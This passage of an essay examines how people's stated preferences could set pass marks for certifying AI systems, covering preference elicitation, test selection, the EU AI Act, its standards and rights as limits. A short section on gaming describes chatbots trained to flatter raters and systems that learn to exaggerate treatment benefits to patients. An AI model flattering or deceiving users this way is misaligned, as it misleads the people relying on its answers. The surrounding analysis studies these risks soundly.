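Someone also has to choose the distribution from which the weights are drawn. If every weight from 0 to 1 were equally likely, B would beat A in 86% of draws, whereas the ten people in the user study split five to five. Random weights can show which preferences would change a verdict, but not how many people hold them.

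Worst-case methods do not assign probabilities to weights. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) keeps every set of weights that fits a person's answers, allowing for some inconsistency, and recommends the option with the best worst-case utility or the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score available under the same weights. Suppose the plausible weights for the cancer test run from 0.844 to 0.891. A would score at most 3.9 points below B, and B would score at most 4.8 points below A, so A has the smaller worst-case regret.

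Vayanos and colleagues also choose questions to improve the final recommendation, so they don't ask about weights that could not change it. In simulations, this gave better worst-case results than existing methods. They applied the method to housing allocation in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 homes had become available in a year. They used historical data to build alternative allocation policies that differed in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation, and designed questions to learn how the housing agency values each.

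A buyer has to choose a system, so it is sensible to pick the one with the smallest worst-case regret. A certifier can be stricter and certify a system only if it passes under every plausible set of weights. This protects people with unusual preferences, but a single careless or extreme answer can widen the range of weights until no system passes. The certifier should decide which answers count as plausible before seeing which systems they would exclude.

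### Choosing the next test

Some tests are too expensive to run by the thousand. SEED-SET, a method by Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, uses people's preferences to decide which scenario to test next. It combines two statistical models, each of which gives a prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty. One predicts measurable outcomes, such as cost or fire damage, from the details of a scenario. The other learns from pairwise comparisons how a stakeholder would judge those outcomes. SEED-SET then picks the pair of scenarios with the highest value of

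expected information about outcomes + expected information about judgments + predicted preference score.

The method needs the last term to avoid testing scenarios that nobody cares about, but if it used that term alone, it could settle too early on one kind of scenario.

Parashar and colleagues tested SEED-SET on three simulated problems. In the first, a planner decides where to add small energy sources to a power network, and the outcomes are even voltage, cost, service to neglected areas and resilience. In the second, a drone decides whether to spray fire retardant on buildings or keep exploring, and SEED-SET searches for situations with high chemical damage and a high risk of spreading fire. The third concerns routes through streets with schools and pedestrians. SEED-SET found up to twice as many of the best test cases as rival methods, and covered the range of scenarios 1.25 times as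 well. Its advantage was greatest when scenarios had many details. A single model that did not use the measurable outcomes beat random testing on a small power network but failed on a larger one.

GPT-4o, rather than people, made the comparisons in these experiments, following a written rule such as "put service to neglected areas first, then cost". SEED-SET measured success with a formula written to match that rule. The results therefore show that the method can find scenarios that fit a known preference, which is easier than learning what a real stakeholder wants. Changing the prompt, the model or its randomness setting made little difference, but all of these evaluators were language models too. In a check against real travel data, GPT-4o was given records of 12 people and judged which generated travellers would prefer to fly. The travellers it chose matched real air passengers fairly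 well on travel time and group size, but their average waiting time was nearly twice as long, which SEED-SET attributes to the simulator.

SEED-SET assumes that people report their preferences truthfully and that these preferences stay fixed. It allows for random errors in their answers, but not for changes in the preferences themselves. The kidney study, however, found that people's answers to close cases varied from day to day. SEED-SET also assumes that the system does not change during testing and that the list of relevant outcomes is complete.

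A certifier cannot estimate a failure rate from SEED-SET's results, because the method searches for particular scenarios instead of sampling ordinary use. Ten failures in 100 chosen scenarios might correspond to one failure in 10,000 ordinary ones. A certifier would do better to use SEED-SET to find weaknesses and then run a separate test on randomly sampled ordinary use for the certificate.

### Change after certification

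A certificate describes one version of a system, one range of uses and the preferences people had when they were asked. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aviation can work with limited evidence. A test programme of perhaps a thousand flights cannot show that an aircraft type will be free of failures over a hundred million flights. Together with evidence about how the manufacturer developed the software, it may justify confidence that a small fleet will be free of failures for its first six months. If those months go well, the added experience supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

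AI certificates could grow in the same way, starting with a few clinics. But experience with one version provides little evidence about the next if an update changes the behaviour in question. A new model, new instructions or access to new tools should trigger a new test against the same standard. For a small update, the certifier could first repeat a fixed set of cases and run the full test only if the answers change. The certifier should keep those cases secret so that the developer can't train on them.

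A system should get a new test when its use goes beyond what the certificate covers, for example when a chatbot tested on adults starts to answer teenagers. It should also get one when it fails too often in use. At the tolerated rate of 1%, a chatbot would fail in about 100 of 10,000 chest-pain conversations, and 120 or more failures would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. A certifier that checks every month needs thresholds that account for the repeated checks, because otherwise a system that meets the standard will eventually trigger a false alarm.

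New facts can change people's preferences even when the system stays the same. If a painless blood test replaces the biopsy that follows a false alarm, patients may accept more false alarms. The certifier could ask a small panel the same questions every year and watch for answers that approach the flip point. If the certifier chose A over B because a missed cancer counted as much as seven false alarms, a rise to 20 would leave the choice unchanged, but a fall to six would reverse it, and even a fall to 6.5 would justify a full survey. The certifier should also run a new survey when the system is used for people the original survey left out, or when a harm appears that the original questions did not cover.

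## Where can stated preferences enter certification rules today?

The European Union's main law on AI, the AI Act, leaves open several decisions that a preference survey could inform, but it does not require anyone to run one. Its detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, and AI in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must manage its risks, test it, check it against the Act's requirements and put the CE mark on it.

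These duties do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for recruitment, credit and similar uses. For medical devices and other regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the changes. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if some standards are still missing.

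### Who judges that a risk is acceptable

The table lists the points in this process where someone has to make a value judgment.

| Step | What someone has to judge | Who judges | Part that affected people play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risks | Which harms to look for and which safeguards to choose | Provider | Involvement "when relevant", according to a non-binding passage |
| Accepting the remaining risk | How much harm is tolerable | Provider | No duty to consult them |
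| Testing | Which metrics and pass marks suit the system's purpose | Provider | No duty to consult them |
| Writing technical standards | What counts as good practice | A European committee | They can comment on drafts, and some organisations represent them |
| Checking conformity | Whether the evidence is good enough | Provider or an outside body | No duty to consult them |
| Assessing effects on rights before use | Which harms matter in this setting | Public authorities and some companies | They "could" take part |

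*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards for the rest, and ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes that judgment. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the private European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, would leave it to the provider. Providers would have to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft specifies no acceptable levels. In principle, two makers of recruitment software could tolerate very different rates of wrongly rejected applicants and both follow the standard.

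Under the European Commission's *Recital 65*, the non-binding passage in the table, providers should explain their choice of safeguards and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. While the Act was under negotiation, *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* argued for amending it so that judgments of acceptable risk would take account of reasonableness, costs and benefits, and involve stakeholders more. The final Article 9 limits the provider's duty to what is technically feasible and does not require consultation. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the result a compromise and notes that legislators departed from a broader approach centred on whether society accepts a particular use of AI.

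Stated preferences can enter most clearly through the rule on testing. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A provider could ask job applicants and recruiters which errors matter most, derive a pass mark from their answers and record it before the tests begin.

Such a survey might even count as evidence under the draft standard. One annex covers objective evidence for setting risk criteria, which the draft defines broadly as data supporting the existence or truth of something. A sound survey seems to fit that definition, at least as evidence of what people find acceptable.

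Some organisations must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a legal introduction to the Act, explains that this duty covers public authorities and anyone who uses such systems to assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A private employer that uses one to screen CVs is usually exempt. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, organisations carrying out an assessment "could involve" representatives of the groups likely to be affected. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, considers such involvement essential and wants the Commission to consult the public on the questionnaire for these assessments.

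Article 43 lets providers of recruitment and benefits software carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Outside organisations, called notified bodies, are involved for some biometric systems and for many regulated products, including many medical devices. The CE mark on recruitment software will therefore be based on the provider's own declaration. It would not count as certification under the Schwartz Reisman Institute's definition, which requires an independent body.

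### One standard finished, others in draft

Technical standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. By late 2026, the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026.

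CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. The standard covers how a company works, so a provider could meet it and still tolerate a failure rate that most applicants would reject.

The risk-management draft went out for comment in May 2026, as did drafts on cybersecurity and on logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is scheduled for publication in January 2027, and its standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, *prEN 18229-1*, is scheduled for May 2027.

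To catch up, CEN and CENELEC have shortened their approval process. National standards bodies normally hold a public enquiry on a draft and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can now skip the vote if the enquiry goes well, and that comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. The organisations call this exceptional and temporary, but a disability group could point out a missing harm during the enquiry and see the standard published without the correction.

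Before citing a standard, the Commission checks whether it leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests. A risk standard that sets no acceptable levels of risk is hard to reconcile with the first criterion. But a single limit for every kind of high-risk system would make little sense, because a wrongly rejected job application and a missed tumour are different harms. Preference studies would be most useful in standards for particular uses, which could set their own limits.

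### Who writes the standards

JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, consists of experts appointed by national standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the committee's work involves both technical matters and "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights.

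Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society organisation, had complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The European Commission replied that it had no official figures on membership. It pointed to a committee questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission didn't give the number of responses in its reply, and outsiders can't open the platform that holds the results. A headcount also doesn't show who has time to draft text and attend every meeting.

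The Commission also defended industry's role, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It added that AI companies could not take part if the committee adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups. That is a good argument against banning people with a commercial interest, but it doesn't justify keeping their affiliations secret, since disclosing them would exclude nobody.

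In an annex to the reply, CEN and CENELEC write that under their rules working documents should not leave the bodies involved, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry. They also say they have done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

Four organisations with EU funding represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standard-setting. The consumer organisation ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, which covers all their standards work, not only AI. They have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on the risk-management standard, ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under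 the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that the draft risk-management standard explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people. But the Commission acknowledges that long procedures, costs and a lack of specialist skills make it hard for such organisations to contribute.

ANEC's experts can argue for consumers, but that is different from measuring how many wrongly rejected applicants consumers would accept for faster decisions. A jointly funded preference study would give all four organisations more specific evidence to bring to the committee.

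The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Its decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration because the Commission monitors the standards bodies and reviews the substance of their standards, but it encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency. The EU's highest court has already ruled that the public has a right to see finished standards of this kind. The court did not decide whether this right extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, according to the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

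### Voluntary standards from IEEE and ISO

IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by the engineering association IEEE, describes how to turn stakeholders' values into design requirements:

1. The organisation describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect.
2. It asks selected stakeholders about benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and moral duties, then ranks the values that emerge.
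3. It translates the important values into "ethical value requirements", and these into technical requirements.
4. It designs the system to reduce the risk of violating them.

A value register records the links between these steps. Suppose a job applicant says a career break to care for a child should not count against her. The value is fair treatment of parents, and the requirement is that a career break alone must not lower an applicant's rank. A test could then compare pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year break, and the system would pass if the break lowered the rank in at most 1% of pairs. Anyone who later wants to raise the limit to 10% can use the register to trace the limit back to the applicant's concern.

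IEEE 7000 specifies a process, but the organisation decides the outcome because it selects the stakeholders and approves the ranking of values. A company could follow every step, record that parents wanted equal treatment and still give that value a low priority. The 1% is a separate decision, and the standard does not require a survey to set it.

IEEE's CertifAIEd programme also assesses products. Trained assessors examine an AI system for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The criteria come from IEEE's expert groups, so the public's preferences affect the result only if those experts took them into account.

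Organisations can have their management systems for AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. Auditors check that an organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and corrects problems. They might confirm that a software company has a procedure for setting error limits, but the certificate would not show that its recruitment software stays within a limit that applicants would accept.

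The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the AI Act's quality-management requirements because its concept of risk and overall aim are too different from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to the organisation's own goals. The European risk-management draft defines it as the probability and severity of harm, and says it is not meant for managing risks faced by organisations.

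### Do labels change public trust?

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed a separate, nationally representative sample of 302. A certification label increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well a system works.

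*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals had no general effect on trust, but trust rose among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. These participants may already have been more trusting in general, so the result doesn't prove that a more respected issuer would make a seal more effective.

Both studies measured reactions to labels in a research setting, and people may pay less attention to a mark when applying for a real job. More trust is desirable only if the system deserves it. The eye-screening systems that Rudnicka and colleagues tested all had the CE mark but differed widely in accuracy, so a label that raised trust in all of them equally would mislead some patients. It would help to print the main error rates next to the mark and to name the groups whose preferences set the limit.

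### Advice and proposals in the United States

In the United States, the best-known federal framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. On measurement, it advises organisations to consult outside experts, users and affected communities, but only as far as their own risk tolerance makes this necessary. It also advises them to let people report problems and appeal decisions, and to use this feedback in their evaluation metrics. Like the European draft, it lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

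The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reviews state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals for having outside assessors check AI systems. It argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more perspectives, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to know and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Congress has not made such assessments a general requirement, and even if it did, an outside assessor who applied the developer's own pass mark would be enforcing the developer's preferences.

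The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) points out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and argues that decision subjects should help choose among them. Decision subjects are the people an AI system helps make decisions about, such as job applicants, people who need a housing voucher or defendants seeking bail.

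Its model is the FDA's Patient Representative Program, which is separate from the agency's use of preference surveys. The FDA recruits and trains patients, who then take part in decisions on trial design, measures of success, benefits and risks, and product labels. The memo proposes three uses of this idea for AI:

- The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, would involve representatives when it buys AI decision systems.
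- NIST would involve them in its work on standards.
- Congress could include a similar programme in future AI laws.

All three are only proposals. The memo warns of "participation washing", or inviting people for show and giving them no influence. A vote on the pass mark would be one safeguard, but the weights would still have to come from a broader survey.

### A criterion for hiring software

Suppose an employer can choose between two programs that shortlist job applicants and tests both on 200 applicants from each of two groups. Recruiters judged 100 applicants in group 1 and 50 in group 2 to be qualified. The numbers are invented.

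| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from group 1 | 90 of 200 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Shortlisted from group 2 | 55 of 200 (27.5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Qualified but rejected, group 1 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| Qualified but rejected, group 2 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

Program A treats qualified applicants from the two groups alike, while Program B shortlists the same share of each group. People who trust the recruiters' judgment of who is qualified have good reason to prefer A, but those who suspect that the recruiters underrated group 2 may prefer B.

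Suppose a representative survey finds that applicants favour equal treatment of qualified people and would accept a gap of at most five percentage points between the two groups' rejection rates. The criterion could then require a test to show, with 95% confidence, that the gap is no larger than that. A's measured gap is zero, but the test included so few qualified applicants that the true gap could be as large as about 11 points, so its results are not enough. If both rates stayed at 20%, the test would need about 350 qualified applicants from each group.

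The tester also needs to know each applicant's group, which can be sensitive information. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amended Act lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary.

From December 2027, a provider could adopt this criterion as one of the predefined thresholds that Article 9 requires. The provider would then have to test its system against the criterion, and an authority could ask to see the results. But a rival provider could choose another metric or a gap of ten points, and applicants could not insist on five. An employer could bind its supplier to the criterion in the purchase contract. A public office that used similar software to decide on benefits could discuss the survey results in its assessment of fundamental rights, though the Act would not require it to follow them.

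New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, already requires a different metric. Employers that use automated hiring tools must commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares the rates at which the tool selects people from different groups. The ratio of these rates is 0.61 (27.5/45) for A and 1 for B, so B looks better in the audit even though the applicants in the survey would choose A. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may still use A, but the survey would not excuse the employer from publishing the 0.61 or protect it from a discrimination claim.

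## When should a certifier override what people say they prefer?

The law sometimes overrides survey results, as it does for hiring software. In other cases the certifier decides whether to override them, and may suspect that the people surveyed are prejudiced, badly informed or answering strategically.

The first reason to follow people's answers anyway is that they bear the consequences. Patients live with missed cancers and needless biopsies, so they have a stronger claim than a test laboratory to judge how the two compare. A laboratory that doesn't ask them still makes that judgment, perhaps without noticing, but bases it on how its own staff weigh the two harms.

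Asking people can reveal such hidden choices. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied datasets in which people had labelled one of two chatbot answers as better. They had GPT-4o judge which answer better fitted each of the 21 example principles from the public constitution project. In 15% to 20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so the labeller had to decide which one won and gave no reason. Buyl and colleagues count these decisions to make them visible. If accuracy and reassurance conflict in 100 pairs and the labels favour accuracy in 70, accuracy has a "supremacy" of 0.7 over reassurance.

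Where at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, people still chose the other answer 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in another. Some of that may reflect errors by GPT-4o, which judged what the principles favoured, or a consideration missing from the 21 principles. GPT-4o's own choices contradicted the principles less than 1% of the time, but that figure also relies on its judgement. Still, outsiders can examine and repeat such a calculation, as they can repeat a survey with a new sample, but they can't do the same with an expert's intuition. A certifier should therefore follow stated preferences unless it can name a specific reason not to.

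### Rights as limits

Moral Machine players preferred to spare the young over the old. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibited cars from acting on such a preference. Under its ninth rule, a car facing an unavoidable accident must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, or offset victims against one another. The commission drew on a 2006 judgment of Germany's constitutional court, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments.

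The commission did allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, provided that it lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so such programming is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. A rule that favours the young fails this test, because old people know beforehand that they will bear the extra risk. The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

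Germany has since written the ban on weighing lives by personal features into its much-amended road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). A driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must follow this ban and give human life the highest priority. A vehicle that fails these requirements cannot get an operating permit, whatever people say they prefer in surveys.

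Majorities can also harm a minority without intending to. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that if most raters don't notice certain forms of discrimination, such as antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their ratings will almost certainly cause harm. Averaging people's weights is another problem. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine players to build a system that could make decisions for a car. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse how it averages everyone's weights.

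Suppose that 70% of people care only about one feature of an accident and 30% care only about another. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. In Feffer and colleagues' model, where differences between the options are equally likely to point in any direction, the minority then wins

arctan(0.3/0.7) / 90° ≈ 26%

of the disputed cases, which is less than its 30% share. If the two groups want nearly opposite things, with weights pointing 150° apart instead of 90°, the minority wins only about 13%.

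The majority can do even better by misreporting. If it claims weights of 0.90 and −0.43 instead of 1 and 0, the averages become 0.63 and 0, and the minority loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute once both groups have settled on reports that neither wants to change, though groups that are similar in size and almost diametrically opposed never settle. The model assumes two uniform groups that report their weights directly, and real factions would know less about each other, but the 26% figure does not depend on misreporting.

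Other ways of combining the weights also have faults. Taking the median of each weight removes the reason to lie in this model, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person picked at random gives the minority its fair share on average, but a single draw then decides the ethics of every car.

A certifier can treat rights as limits that a system must stay within before anyone compares scores. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose this structure for AI models in general. In their proposal, options must meet minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and people's preferences decide among those that do. If equal treatment is a limit, no gain in speed or cost can make up for violating it, whereas a large enough gain could outweigh any finite weight on equal treatment.

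The legislature should set these limits, not the certifier. If the certifier could declare a right whenever it disliked a survey result, survey results would never constrain it. But a legislature answers to the majority, so a minority also needs constitutional rights and courts that enforce them.

### Mistaken and adapted preferences

Suppose a patient says a missed cancer is as bad as three false alarms, because she believes the biopsy after a false alarm often causes serious injury. A doctor tells her how rare such injuries are, and she changes her answer to 15. The two cancer classifiers in the earlier example tie when a missed cancer is as bad as 6.4 false alarms, so B does better under her first answer and A does better under her second. The certifier should use her second answer, since the doctor corrected a belief and left the judgment to her.

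Informed preferences are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. Idealised preferences also include what people would want after thinking harder about their values. Kazeev and Phan discuss how a survey could get at such preferences by asking people what they would prefer if a particular belief turned out to be false. They consider this a real improvement over asking for a reaction on the spot, but only a partial one, because people's existing beliefs can still distort their answers.

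Certifiers take a risk when they predict what people would prefer if they were better informed, instead of informing them and asking. An expert who thinks biopsies are trivial will easily conclude that any well-informed patient would agree, and nobody can check that conclusion without asking patients. A certifier can reduce this risk by informing real people, asking them again and counting the second answer even if the experts dislike it. People who disagree about the decision should also check the information participants are given, because a selection of true facts can bias their answers.

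Some informed people will still choose what an expert considers foolish. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving accepts that autonomous people may make objectively unreasonable decisions, and writes that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". That is a good reason to respect a patient's unusual trade-off when only she bears the risk.

Information helps less when people have learned to accept poor treatment. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains Jon Elster's version through the fable of the fox that can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Blind people who have only used chatbots that fail half their requests might call a 20% failure rate acceptable. If a certifier wrote 20% into a standard, the standard would reflect the poor service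 these users were used to.

A certifier should not override a preference just because circumstances shaped it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the test is how the person appraises her own preference. Someone who can no longer run and has come to love swimming does not need correcting. A certifier could apply this test by showing the blind users a system that fails 2% of requests, telling them what sighted users get, and asking whether they still accept a 20% failure rate.

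The system under test may have changed what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a criterion based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains compliance by shaping their wishes. A certifier can look for signs of such shaping by comparing the preferences of long-term users with those of similar people who have never used the system. A difference would not prove manipulation, because users also learn, but it would be a reason to ask users how they formed their preferences.

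### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the target at all, even fair and informed ones.

1. People construct preferences from their values, their reasons and the norms around them, so preferences are not basic.
2. A person's preferences change over time and between situations. When they conflict, the preferences alone can't show which of them a system should follow.
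3. Each system has a role, and a role comes with norms. A good assistant respects its user's values and avoids harming others, and a self-driving car follows the rules of the road.
4. People disagree about these norms, so everyone affected should negotiate them and arrive at standards that nobody could reasonably reject.

AI systems should meet negotiated standards for their roles, and preferences are only evidence of what those standards should be. The researchers give the example of a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy having one, but this doesn't show that they think it right to build one, all things considered, so a developer who averaged their answers would mistake enjoyment for approval.

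The fourth step is the weak point because the parties may never agree. Tan and colleagues reply that a system can follow norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that where a system barely affects outsiders, each group can use its own norms. They also expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Kazeev and Phan worry instead that the parties may agree on something dishonest or unlawful, and that the procedure will make it look legitimate.

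Role-based standards suit certification well because a certificate already sets requirements for a particular use. But setting those standards still requires eliciting people's preferences. Everyone can agree that a good triage system does not leave emergencies waiting, yet disagree about whether it may miss 1% of them or 0.1%, and a stricter limit will usually mean more false alarms. Negotiators need to know which trade-offs the people they represent would accept. An expert relying on hypothetical agreement needs this evidence even more, because without it the expert is guessing what others would agree to.

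The argument does change which questions belong in a survey. It would be better to ask people which limit they could accept if they didn't know whether they would be the patient whose emergency the system misses or the one whose care is delayed by a false alarm. Asking "Which system would you rather use?" encourages them to think only of themselves. The survey should also collect reasons, so that negotiators can distinguish an objection that others ought to respect from a dislike of the system's tone.

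### Gaming the criteria

Developers who know what raters like can train a system to please them, as some did for chatbot leaderboards. Kazeev and Phan point out that people reward agreement more consistently than correction, and that raters without expertise judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length. Training on their approval can therefore produce a system that is persuasive but wrong. The people who set the standard can also manipulate it, because almost any voting rule sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences.

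Secrecy partly helps against both. Developers can't train on secret test cases, but they can still learn the raters' tastes from their own customers. Keeping the criteria secret as well would be worse, because developers would not know what to aim for and the public could not object. Secrecy also makes it harder for participants to work out how to misreport their preferences. The majority in the example would need to know the minority's size and weights to arrive at −0.43, though it might guess both from an earlier survey.

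Rotating test cases limits the damage when they leak, and rotating raters makes a panel harder to lobby. Suppose a certifier draws a new panel of 20 people at random each year. An organised group that makes up 30% of the population would hold a majority of seats in about 2% of draws, but a group that makes up 60% would do so in about 76%. Rotation therefore protects a panel from a small lobby but doesn't protect a minority from a large majority. It doesn't stop flattery either, because the new raters will probably enjoy it as much as the old ones. The certifier also has to keep some cases the same each year to tell whether systems have improved.

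Outcome measures are the best defence against systems that merely sound good. Before testing a health chatbot, a certifier could commit in writing to counting how many users with urgent symptoms see a doctor within a day. A chatbot that users love would then fail if it left them at home. But outcomes take time to observe, and a developer can improve its results by turning away difficult users. Someone must also choose which outcome to measure. Kazeev and Phan note that one could score educational advice by earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they treat a contested choice between such goals as a legitimate matter of values. People's preferences therefore still matter when the certifier chooses what to measure.

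Judging a system by outcomes can even reward lying. Patients who overestimate how well a treatment works are more likely to keep taking it, so a system judged only by their recovery would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan therefore make honesty a separate requirement that no good result can outweigh. A certifier could test for honesty by asking a system the same question in several ways and checking whether its stated confidence shifts towards what the user seems to want to hear.

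### Law, evidence and preference for a driverless shuttle

A German town that wants a driverless shuttle could divide the criteria like this.

| Criterion | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The shuttle does not weigh lives by personal features | Law |
| Passengers can switch off the driving function at any time | Law |
| The shuttle causes less harm than human drivers | Evidence, against a minimum that the ethics commission recommends |
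| It recognises its limits and comes to a safe stop | Law sets the requirement, and evidence shows whether the shuttle meets it |
| How much longer a trip may take for extra safety above the minimum | Preference |
| How the shuttle stores and shares its data | The keeper's preference, within legal limits |

The last row shows that the same law can both provide for people's preferences and override them. Under the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the software must give the vehicle's registered keeper choices about storing and transmitting data. But the keeper must still record certain data, such as position and speed, and give the authorities the data they need for their tasks.

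Suppose the manufacturer offers four versions of the driving software and has tested each for 30 million kilometres. Human drivers on comparable routes cause 10 injuries per 10 million kilometres. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Considers age in an emergency | Injuries per 10 million km | 95% upper limit | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 2.6 | 18 minutes |
| 2 | No | 8 | 11.3 | 15 minutes |
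| 3 | No | 2 | 3.9 | 24 minutes |
| 4 | No | 4 | 6.5 | 18 minutes |

Version 1 has the fewest injuries, and residents might well say in a survey that they like how it spares children. It still fails, because the law forbids it to consider age. Version 2 is the fastest and had fewer injuries than human drivers, but its upper limit is above 10, so the tests have not shown that it is safer. The manufacturer could test Version 2 further, but more testing would not make Version 1 legal.

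That leaves Versions 3 and 4, and here the town should follow its residents. Version 4 saves six minutes per trip but causes two more injuries per 10 million kilometres than Version 3. The town should choose Version 4 if residents would accept three extra injuries for those six minutes, and Version 3 if they would accept at most one. Passengers may say three and pedestrians one, since only passengers save the time. As long as both versions are also safer for pedestrians than human drivers are, neither choice breaks a limit, and the elected council has to decide how much each group counts.
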